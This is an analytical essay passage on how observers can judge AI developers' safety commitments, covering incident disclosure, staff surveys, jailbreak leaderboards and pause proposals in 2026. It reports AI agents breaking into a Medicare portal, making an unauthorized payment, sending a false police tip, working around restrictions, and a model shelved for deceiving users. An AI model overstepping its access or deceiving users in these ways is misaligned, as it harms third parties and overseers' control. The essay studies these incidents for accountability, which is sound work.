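A company writes its own safety framework and chooses which spending figures to publish. It has less control over accidents involving its models, what its employees say, and the results of tests that outsiders run. But it still decides how hard to look for accidents, what employees may say without losing their jobs, and which testers get internal access. Before relying on such evidence, an observer should ask how it became public and what similar evidence stayed private.

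### Why counting incidents misleads

The number of incidents a company discloses depends on how many it had, how many it noticed and how many of those it reported:

disclosed incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Two invented companies show how far the result can stray from the truth:

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 20 | 60 |
| Share detected | 80% | 25% |
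| Share of detected incidents disclosed | 100% | 20% |
| Disclosed incidents | 16 | 3 |

A ranking by disclosed incidents would favor the second company, even though it had three times as many incidents as the first. If the second company then began to detect 75 percent of its incidents and disclose them all, it would report 45, fifteen times as many as before, even though it had no more incidents than before.

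For *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared medication errors in eight hospital units, expecting better-led teams to make fewer. The better-led units had higher recorded error rates, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report mistakes.

An observer can learn more from how long a company took to find and report an incident, whether its reports later proved incomplete, and what it gave up to prevent a repeat.

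### OpenAI's 19 cases and the Medicare breach

OpenAI began publishing reports on misbehaving models after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Its voluntary policy from September, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, describes how it selects and discloses these cases. By mid-October it had disclosed 19 cases. According to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), most dated from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. For example, on June 26 a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI found out in September.

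The total of 19 cases doesn't measure how often OpenAI's models misbehave. One case covers 27 separate summaries to which a model had added unauthorized instructions (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). The cluster of cases in May and June could mean that the models from those months were unusually persistent, or just that OpenAI searched those months most thoroughly. OpenAI also relies partly on AI models to grade other models' work. When one model took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access, the grader did not consistently flag the behavior.

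The best-documented delay began on June 19, Australian time. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved data that wasn't public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
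|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of agent runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| September 23 | The prime minister tells the public | 96 |

The first 54 days show that OpenAI's monitoring failed to catch the breach when it happened. The next 29 days reveal more about its priorities, because people at the company knew about the breach and had not yet told the agency. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to give the government a full account and needed time to investigate. OpenAI now says it should have shared preliminary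 findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologized for both the breaches and its response.

OpenAI could easily have sent a preliminary warning. The security flaw was still there in September, so for four weeks the company knew about a weakness that the agency couldn't repair because nobody had reported it. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patients' records, but another intruder might have done more harm. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*).

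Australia's agencies account for part of the later delay. Staff took about 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email, and the news took another week to reach the prime minister's office. But OpenAI had sent the email to an inbox meant for tips from the public, and a company that wanted a quick response would have telephoned someone.

OpenAI's disclosure criteria also affect the count of incidents. It judged that an incident at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not qualify because the agent's activity "seemed consistent with public access." According to Information Age, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to Medicare. Both accounts can be true, since a failed attempt leaves the agent with only public data. But a failed attempt shows what the agent was willing to do. A company that reports only successful intrusions will also disclose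 fewer incidents when its targets have good defenses.

OpenAI had previously been slow to disclose incidents. It confirmed its part in the Hugging Face attack five days after Hugging Face made the attack public. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks about another incident, involving its agents and a German wiki, and said nothing. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki incident did not fit neatly into either category for which the EU code sets reporting deadlines. The September framework is an improvement on that record, and observers can test it by checking whether OpenAI discloses later incidents sooner.

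### Anthropic's searches and the false police tip

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to begin a large review of its own records. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during tests. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing quickly, but it had not noticed the incidents before that review.

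The first search was also incomplete. It covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) but missed a set that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic came across that set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation group. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says this search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

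The search found all four known incidents again, which is useful evidence that it works. A search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four just one time in sixteen. However, all four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner, where a setup mistake had connected Claude to the internet, although Claude had been told it was in a simulation. A search that reliably finds incidents this similar may still miss other kinds of misbehavior. Claude also did the second stage of the review, so a blind spot shared by Claude models could have affected both the misbehavior and the search for it.

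In October Anthropic disclosed more incidents, which it considered much less severe. In the most awkward one, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), 81 days after the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police hadn't known about the tip until then. Their records showed that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

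Anthropic attributes most of these incidents to "persistence," meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The company says it is changing its training to make this less likely. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal and says the company has notified every government agency involved. The police records support the claim of minimal impact for the false tip. But a spam filter, rather than Anthropic's monitoring, prevented the harm, so the lack of damage is not evidence that the company had the risk under control.

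### What the companies gave up afterward

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring. This has a real drawback, because customers use Claude on the open web and stored pages are a poorer test of how it will behave there. But the suspension came ten weeks after Anthropic first reported that its models had reached real systems by accident, and by then governments were asking questions. OpenAI made a similar change and now gives models stored web content in training and testing. The suspension is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic cares more about safety than its main competitor. Better evidence would be records of how long it lasts, who decides to end it, and whether Anthropic delays a product because of it.

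OpenAI also made some larger sacrifices. Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Alex Heath's report that the company paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold while it introduced new safeguards. Sam Altman told Heath that OpenAI had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, but did not say how much. In late September the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's tendency to deceive users. That decision was partly ordinary quality control, since a deceptive model would have been hard to sell to businesses. Even so, a company that wanted only to appear responsible could have published its incident reports and kept training.

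### Who speaks and who stays silent

Employees see decisions that never appear in incident reports, but outsiders hear from very few employees, usually after they have left.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent for the risk of extinction within a decade, while judging current models low-risk. Both regard the danger as serious, but Hubinger stayed. A resignation may therefore depend less on how dangerous someone thinks AI is than on whether they think working inside the company still helps.

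By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit too and called the company's culture "broken." OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Few people were in a better position to compare OpenAI's safety reports with the work behind them, so Robinson's criticism is more informative than a stranger's would be. But nobody can check whether a culture is broken. If a former employee names a meeting, a date and a test that managers skipped, investigators know what to look for and the company has a chance to prove the claim wrong.

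People who leave are not a random sample of the staff. Some resign because of what they saw, but others may exaggerate problems because they lost an argument, want to start a competing company, or plan to campaign for regulation. Employees who stay have reasons to understate problems. An engineer might own $2 million in company shares and expect another $3 million over the next three years. If public criticism lowered the share price by 1 percent, the engineer would lose at most $50,000, while losing the job would cost $3 million. The shares therefore encourage silence mainly because the company can stop granting them, rather than because criticism might reduce their value.

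A company may also be able to threaten to take away shares that employees have already earned. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that, under OpenAI's exit documents, departing employees could lose such shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI abandoned the terms after the report. Before then, a former employee's silence was almost no evidence that the company was well run, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the person was content or afraid to speak.

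The same reasoning applies to rules for current staff. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as a form of misconduct. An employee who takes a concern to a journalist therefore risks dismissal, so an observer needs to know whether safer ways of reporting exist and whether anyone uses them. Most companies with trade secrets have such a rule, and it doesn't prove that OpenAI wants to hide safety problems.

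The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has separate indicators for whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Judging Meta by its policy alone would be misleading. The policy scored reasonably well, but the Index's reviewers found that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The Index found no clear whistleblowing channel at the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud and advised both to set one up. It also found no reported incidents at either company, but that could be because employees had nowhere to report problems.

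### Asking the whole staff repeatedly

An anonymous survey of all employees would reach those who neither resign nor speak to journalists. Researchers in other industries have used such surveys for decades to study safety climate, employees' shared view of how much priority safety gets at work. The psychologist Dov Zohar developed an early questionnaire in 20 Israeli industrial companies and published the results in 1980. His *Thirty Years of Safety Climate Research* (2010) distinguishes espoused priorities, which managers declare, from enacted ones, which employees infer from what managers do when safety conflicts with production.

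Employees' views of the priorities their company acts on, as opposed to those it states, can predict accidents. In *A Group-Level Model of Safety Climate* (2000), Zohar asked workers in 53 groups at one manufacturing company about their supervisors' safety practices. Their answers predicted how many minor injuries needing medical attention each group had over the next five months, even after Zohar adjusted for how risky the work was. Views also varied between groups, so a company-wide average would have hidden the most dangerous teams.

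A survey taken after an accident is harder to interpret because employees think worse of their company's safety once someone has been hurt. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, pooled earlier studies and found that injuries predicted an organization's safety climate better than the climate predicted injuries. Repeating the survey on fixed dates would help show whether employees' opinions fell before the accident or after it.

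For an AI developer, each question about what managers say could have a partner about what they do:

| What managers say | What managers do |
|---|---|
| Senior managers say that safety comes before launch dates | When a safety test last threatened a launch date, managers moved the date |
| Managers tell us to report problems | People who reported problems last year still get good projects |
| The safety team has the authority to stop a release | The safety team has delayed or stopped a release in the past year |

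Employees could rate each statement from 1 to 5. A company that averages 4.6 for the first column and 3.0 for the second has a wider gap than one that averages 3.9 and 3.7, and should worry an investor more despite its higher average in the first column. Small changes between surveys mean little, because with 100 randomly chosen respondents each time and typical variation in their answers, an average could move by almost 0.3 through chance alone.

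Resignations can also make the results look better. If 80 employees rate their company's conduct at 4 and 20 rate it at 2, the average is 3.6. If ten of the critics quit, it rises to about 3.8, even though managers have changed nothing. The survey should therefore include people who left during the past year, and the company should publish the response rate. An outside organization should run the survey and withhold results for very small teams, whose members would otherwise be easy to identify. Respondents could then criticize their employer anonymously, unlike the more than 1,100 AI company employees who signed a public letter in July 2026.

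Nobody yet knows whether such a survey would predict accidents at AI companies. Catastrophes are too rare to test it against, and a team's mistakes may harm people far from its offices. Researchers could instead test it against minor incidents, such as models acting without authorization or staff skipping a required review, as Zohar's study did with minor injuries. This would work only if the company searched every team's records equally thoroughly.

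### Giving every model the same test

A developer can spend a fortune on safeguards that don't work. Outside testers can measure the result directly by running the same attacks on every company's model. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, did this in July 2026 with four leading models. It estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these estimates:

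| Model | Developer | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is at least 240-fold, so even a large error in the estimates would not reverse their order. The test can't rank Anthropic against OpenAI, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model and knows only that the cost is probably above $14,000. That figure doesn't show that the two models are secure, because FAR.AI assumed an attacker who makes little effort, and found that for some models an expert could discover about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

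These results are better evidence of a company's priorities than test scores usually are, because FAR.AI concluded that defenses already exist for every weakness it found and that other developers use them. Google almost certainly had the money and engineers to adopt them. However, its model was about four months older than Claude Fable 5, and some of the defenses may have been less widely known when Google released it. Testing Google's and xAI's later models against the same attacks will provide better evidence, because both companies will have had a public warning and known defenses to adopt.

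Identical tests can still give an unfair comparison. A safeguard matters more on a model that could give an attacker real help, so the price of breaking it should be reported beside a measure of the model's dangerous abilities. A developer could also improve its score by making its model refuse anything that mentions chemistry or computer security, which would inconvenience students and do little for safety, so testers should also count refusals of harmless requests. Companies can prepare specifically for a test once it is public, though FAR.AI made this harder by withholding some of its attacks.

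Outsiders can test a released model without its developer's permission, but they need permission to examine what happens inside the company. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that some of OpenAI's training runs had gone unmonitored. OpenAI had let the testers in, allowed the damaging result to be published, and has since extended its monitoring to all such runs. Marking it down for the gap while giving full marks to a developer that has never let outsiders examine its monitoring would repeat the mistake of counting incidents. To compare developers fairly, an observer should ask each of them which outsiders have examined its internal safeguards, how much they could see, whether the company could block publication, and which requests for access it refused.

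## Finding out why words and conduct differ

When a company breaks a clear promise about safety, the right remedy depends on the cause. Fines may change the conduct of a company that never meant to keep its promise, but they will do less for a company whose engineers had never heard of the promise. Critics tend to call the company dishonest and defenders tend to blame its competitors, but both are guessing at the cause.

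Five explanations cover most cases. The company may have been insincere from the start. It may have meant what it said but given in to temptation when a competitor got ahead. It may have been uncertain about the risk and changed its mind. Its written policy may have had little connection to its daily work, which sociologists call decoupling. Or people inside the company may have disagreed, and those who made the promise lost the argument.

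### Five explanations for four skipped tests

In this invented case, a developer promised that outside experts would test every model before release, then skipped the tests for 4 of its next 12 models. Each explanation predicts something different about those four:

| Explanation | What would separate it from the others |
|---|---|
| Insincerity | Records from the week of the promise show that managers had no plan or budget for keeping it |
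| Temptation under competition | All four skipped tests came just after a rival's launch, and in calmer months the company had asked for a rule that would have stopped it |
| Uncertainty about the risk | Engineers had recorded why those four models looked less dangerous, and had added tests for models that looked worse than expected |
| Decoupling | The company skipped tests just as often when it was under no pressure, and the teams that released the models didn't know about the promise |
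| Disagreement inside the company | All four models came from one division, whose head had opposed the promise |

Even four cases can be informative. If 6 of the 12 releases came just after a rival's launch, four tests skipped at random would all fall among those six only 3 percent of the time. An investigator who finds that pattern has good reason to suspect that competition led the company to skip the tests.

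Insincerity is the hardest explanation to establish, because an insincere company can falsely claim after the fact that the risk looked low or that competition left it no choice. Records written before the promise are the best evidence, since nobody had a reason to write them for an investigator.

Timing alone can make an explanation unlikely. xAI published a limit on dishonesty and one week later released a model that exceeded it. If the limit applied to that model, which xAI denies, new evidence about the risk is unlikely to explain why the company ignored it so soon. The company might never have intended to follow the limit, or the people who wrote it might not have spoken to the people who released the model.

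People inside a company can disagree widely. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. Some want to stop training new ones entirely. If training continues, it is because those employees lacked the authority to stop it, not because they were insincere. An observer can test this explanation when a senior manager leaves. If the company's practice changes within weeks while its policy and market stay the same, the earlier practice probably depended on that person.

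### Policies with no effect on the work

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained decoupling in their 1977 article *Institutionalized Organizations*. Organizations adopt many formal structures because regulators, funders and the public expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. A company with a safety office looks responsible, which makes it easier to raise money and recruit. But following every formal rule could slow the work down, so managers keep the rules and let staff work around them, which can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan expected such organizations to avoid close inspection, which would reveal the difference.

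In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell added a second kind of decoupling, in which staff follow the policy but it does little to achieve its purpose. A developer might run every test in its safety framework on every model even though the tests measure the wrong abilities, and an auditor who checks only whether the developer ran them would find full compliance. Bromley and Powell argue that this kind of decoupling has become more common as outsiders monitor organizations more closely, particularly where results are hard to measure.

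After the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, the American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a program whose members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared members' plants with similar plants outside the program from 1988 to 2001, before the program required independent certification. They estimated in 2013 that membership raised a plant's air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 percent. Managers may have ignored the codes, or followed codes that had little effect on emissions. To tell these two kinds of decoupling apart, an investigator would need records of what the plants did as well as the pollution figures.

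For an AI developer, the corresponding records would show whether each required safety review took place and whether it changed anything. If some reviews did not take place, the developer is not following its policy. If the reviews took place but the reviewed models cause as many incidents as comparable models that were not reviewed, the policy itself may be ineffective.

### Temptation or uncertainty: a voucher experiment

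Temptation and uncertainty can lead to the same choices. Suppose a company offers someone $100 now or $130 in a year, and the person thinks its chance of going bankrupt within the year is equally likely to be 2 or 50 percent. Overall, that gives the company a 74 percent chance of surviving the year, so the later payment is worth about $96 on average, and the person takes the $100.

If both payments are moved back a year, the same person prefers to wait. The company has a 74 percent chance of surviving one year and about a 61 percent chance of surviving two, because a company that survives the first year is more likely to be stable. The earlier payment is therefore worth $74 and the later one about $79. Uncertainty about the company explains both choices, though an observer might conclude that the person was tempted by immediate money in the first case.

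Cofone designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. People who expect to be tempted should want precommitment, which means binding themselves now so that a later temptation can't change their choice, as a dieter does by keeping no sweets at home. People who are uncertain should want the freedom to decide after they learn more. Either group might pay a little money for the option it prefers.

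The experiment recruited 357 people across the United States for a one-minute survey about buying coffee. They were offered a $5 Starbucks voucher, or a $7 voucher if they let the researcher publish their name and favorite drink on a website. They could decide immediately or wait a week for an email with more information about the website. All the vouchers went out on the same schedule, regardless of when people decided. In one group, people who waited lost $1 from either voucher, while in another, people who decided immediately did.

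| Group | Chose privacy immediately | Chose disclosure immediately | Decided later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge (119 people) | 30 (25%) | 63 (53%) | 26 (22%) |
| Deciding later cost $1 (118 people) | 24 (20%) | 77 (65%) | 17 (14%) |
| Deciding immediately cost $1 (120 people) | 12 (10%) | 35 (29%) | 73 (61%) |

Cofone infers that uncertainty, more than temptation, drives disclosure. In the second group, 14 percent paid a dollar to keep their options open, while only 10 percent of the third group paid the same to lock in their privacy. Charging for an immediate decision raised the share who waited by 39 percentage points, while charging for waiting lowered it by only 7 points, which was not statistically significant.

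The 39-point rise is weaker evidence than it looks. When deciding immediately cost $1, someone who had already decided to disclose could get $6 at once or $7 by waiting and answering another email. Some of the 61 percent who waited may therefore have just wanted the extra dollar.

The difference between 39 and 7 points is also partly due to the low starting share. Only 22 percent waited when it was free, so a charge could lower that share by 22 points at most, while a reward could raise it by up to 78. The charge deterred about a third of the people who would have waited, and the reward persuaded about half of those who wouldn't have. People still responded more strongly to the reward, but the difference is much smaller when measured this way.

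That leaves the 17 people who paid to wait and the 12 who paid to lock in their privacy. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about three times in ten. In the same group as the 12, 35 people gave up a dollar to disclose immediately, which did not protect their privacy, so they probably just wanted to be finished. Some of the 12 may have wanted the same thing. If so, even fewer people wanted precommitment, which would support Cofone's conclusion.

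The experiment was also a weak test of temptation, because the vouchers could still be up to a week away when participants made the second decision. And as Cofone acknowledges, people who don't foresee their own temptation won't pay to guard against it. The results are compatible with the uncertainty explanation, but they do little to rule out temptation. The method is still useful for finding out whether companies want to be bound or want room to revise.

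### What a sincere flexible policy would contain

A company that expects to be tempted to break its safety commitments should want commitments that are hard to undo. One that doesn't know how dangerous its next model will be should want room to revise its rules, since a threshold it sets today could prove far too strict or far too loose. Anthropic gave two reasons for dropping its unilateral pause commitment. It said that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which is a reason to keep thresholds flexible. It also said that careless competitors might continue while it stopped, which is a reason for a rule that binds everyone.

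Unfortunately, insincere companies want flexibility too, so a preference for it doesn't show that a company is merely uncertain. An observer can ask whether the company accepts conditions that would inconvenience it only if it wanted to revise its policy for the wrong reasons. The wording in this table is invented:

| Element | Wording that limits the company | Wording that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
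| Named evidence for a change | "We will cut outside testing from eight weeks to four if the last four weeks reveal nothing serious in three models in a row, and extend it to twelve if testers miss a serious flaw" | "We will adapt our testing as the science develops" |
| Outside review | "Three experts whom we cannot dismiss must agree that the evidence meets this condition" | "We will consult experts where appropriate" |
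| Published reasons | "We will publish the evidence and both versions 30 days before a change takes effect" | "We will update this page from time to time" |

The limiting version lets the company change its policy in response to new evidence but not out of panic. A rival's launch is not on the list of evidence, and the 30-day delay prevents managers from shortening the tests in the week they most want to. The conditions also let the company tighten the policy. A company that is truly uncertain should sometimes discover that a risk is worse than it thought, so a policy that loosens at every revision suggests a cause other than uncertainty.

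Uncertainty is a poor excuse for taking a step that a company can't reverse. In Cofone's experiment, people kept their options open by waiting. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw the model later, so uncertainty about the model's dangers is a reason to delay. Offering the model only through the developer's own servers is easier to defend, because the developer can shut off access, although that wouldn't undo harm users had already done.

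By this standard, Anthropic's later conduct gives some support to the uncertainty explanation. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the company's Mythos model had removed any doubt that AI models have strategic consequences for whole countries. If Anthropic had wanted flexibility because the evidence was unclear, it should have become stricter after that, and in some ways it did. By November it had postponed training its next model and begun working with independent evaluators inside the company. But it took these steps voluntarily, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says only that Anthropic hopes to formalize them over time.

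### Why a company might pause only if others do

Developers often say they would slow down if their rivals did. A simple two-company game shows when to believe them. Each company either races or pauses, and the numbers represent how good the result is for that company, counting both profit and safety.

| | Rival races | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Company races | 0 for each | 7 for the company, −3 for the rival |
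| Company pauses | −3 for the company, 7 for the rival | 8 for each |

If the rival races, the company gets 0 by racing and −3 by pausing, so it races. If the rival pauses, the company gets 7 by racing and 8 by pausing, so it pauses. Two companies with these payoffs both prefer a joint pause, but they can race indefinitely if neither trusts the other to pause.

The amount of trust they need follows from the same numbers. If *p* is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing is better when

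8*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 7*p*

which means that *p* must be above 75 percent. The requirement becomes harder to meet as the number of rivals grows. If a company has three rivals, each of which will independently pause with a probability of 90 percent, the chance that all three will is only 73 percent. If a single racing rival is enough to spoil the pause, the company will race even though it has good reason to trust each rival separately. Inspectors who can confirm that the others have stopped may be all that such companies need.

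Inspection is no longer enough if the payoffs change slightly. If a company that races while its rival pauses gets 9 instead of 7, the game becomes the prisoner's dilemma that Sen discussed, and both companies will race even though each would get 8 if both paused. A promise to pause if the other company does is then useless, because each company would break it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the developers' situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

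Only a binding rule works in this second game. A penalty of more than 3 for racing makes pausing the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of the violations, the penalty must be more than 6.

A third kind of company would rather race than have everyone pause, perhaps because it doubts the danger. All three race when there is no agreement, but they should respond differently to a proposed rule. If the rule binds them and their rivals and inspectors can verify compliance, the first two have reason to support it, while the third has reason to defeat it or fill it with exceptions. Supporting such a rule is evidence that a company is not of the third kind, provided that the rule has some chance of passing and would force the company to change its plans.

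### The 2026 proposals to slow down together

AI companies and their employees called for a slowdown several times in 2026, but some of these calls committed them to much more than others. On June 4, Anthropic proposed a globally coordinated agreement to slow or temporarily pause development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed for its stock offering only days earlier. The timing is a reason for suspicion, though investors would not obviously pay more for a company that might have to stop training models. Outsiders could learn little from the call in any case, because Anthropic gave up almost nothing by making it while no such agreement was in sight.

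The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed on July 28 and had 1,324 signatories by early August. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that they included senior executives, and Willison (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the signatories were asking to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

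That request is sensible in the first version of the game, because the companies cannot confirm that the others have paused. But someone who would later oppose an actual pause could also sign the letter. It is good evidence that many employees worry about the pace of AI development and weak evidence of what their employers would give up.

On September 12, Amodei (2026) published a more specific plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed that independent evaluators work inside each developer with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, giving up some secrecy. Conditional cooperation needs such evaluators, but those inside Anthropic can reassure only its competitors. Anthropic would still need evaluators inside OpenAI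 before it could trust OpenAI to pause.

Within hours, Elon Musk and Sam Altman had agreed with Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called the direction correct but said the details needed work (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). None of the three named a date or a model in his endorsement. Pachocki had gone further a few days earlier, hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become "commonplace until shared safety bars are established" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Someone who hopes for voluntary slowdowns before any agreement exists is offering to accept some of the disadvantage of going first.

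David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture." That doesn't follow, because in the game a company that sincerely prefers a joint pause will still refuse to pause alone if it expects to lose by doing so. But real companies can slow down by a few weeks instead of stopping, and a sincere one should be willing to do at least that.

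Anthropic did slow down somewhat. On November 30 Amodei outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block training or releases. The law would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself adopted a wait of only 14 days, which Amodei said it might lengthen. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car in fog near the Grand Canyon, and likens the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers per hour when the driver needs to stop.

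A rough calculation supports this criticism. While it waits, a developer loses only the extra speed that the new model would have provided:

delay to the next model = waiting period × (1 − 1 / speed-up)

If the new model would double the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays its successor by 7 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days delays it by 30 to 45. Doubling is probably too high an estimate for a single model. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, but some of that help comes from earlier models, which the company can keep using during the wait.

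The difference between 14 days and 60 could mean that the company will do more if others do, or that it wants credit for a proposal it hopes will fail. A promise to move to 60 days as soon as named competitors did would help show which is true. A sincere company would lose nothing by making the promise if the competitors refused, but an insincere one would risk having to keep it.

The larger sacrifice was a delay of at least six weeks in pre-training Anthropic's next model, from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company says it used the time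 to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Outsiders would still want to know whether the chips and data were ready in November or the run would have been delayed anyway.

On the same day, according to VandeHei and Allen, Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people and for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control. Altman and Brockman's proposal is more informative than Hassabis's endorsement because it sets a condition that a developer could fail to meet. Brockman has also helped to fund a campaign against a patchwork of state AI laws, so it will matter whether he spends comparable sums supporting a federal law with such thresholds.

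### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes rules to serve itself, for example by making them too expensive for new competitors. Sacks accuses Amodei of this because audits and assessments are fixed costs, which large developers can afford but companies with many small, customized models can't. He is right that fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. An audit program that costs $20 million a year would take 0.02 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $100 billion, but 40 percent of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million.

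Amodei usually answers by proposing to spare companies that aren't working at the frontier. Lawfare notes that he repeatedly asks lawmakers to reduce the burdens on smaller developers. If the law exempted every company with revenue below $500 million, the same audits would cost the smallest company it covered 4 percent of its revenue. But an exemption could leave some risks unaddressed. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

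A second version of the charge concerns market leaders rather than start-ups. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. A leader could benefit from a rule that preserves everyone's current position, so its support for the rule is weaker evidence of concern for safety than the same support from a company in third place. Karpf's larger question is whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, which Amodei's sincerity would not settle.

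Of the proposals, mandatory audits fit the charge best, because Anthropic already employs people to do much of the work and a new competitor might not. The waiting period fits it badly. It would not burden a start-up that adapts existing models, and it would weigh most on the company whose research would gain the most speed from its newest model, which may well be Anthropic. The power to block training would also fall on companies at the frontier. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states may exceed, whereas a company trying to protect itself would more likely ask for a limit on what states can require.

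A rule can benefit both the public and the company backing it, so a rule isn't bad just because Anthropic would profit from it. The company's priorities should become clearer if Congress bargains over a bill. If legislators offered to keep the audits and drop the waiting period, a company that mainly wanted protection from competitors would have little reason to object.

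## Combining the evidence into a judgment

An observer who has examined a company's promises, spending, decisions and incidents still has to combine them, and they will rarely all support the same conclusion. A developer may have written a detailed safety framework and delayed one model, but also lobbied against an audit law. Several groups publish scorecards that reduce such a record to a grade. The best known for AI developers is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute has published since 2024.

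### How the AI Safety Index works

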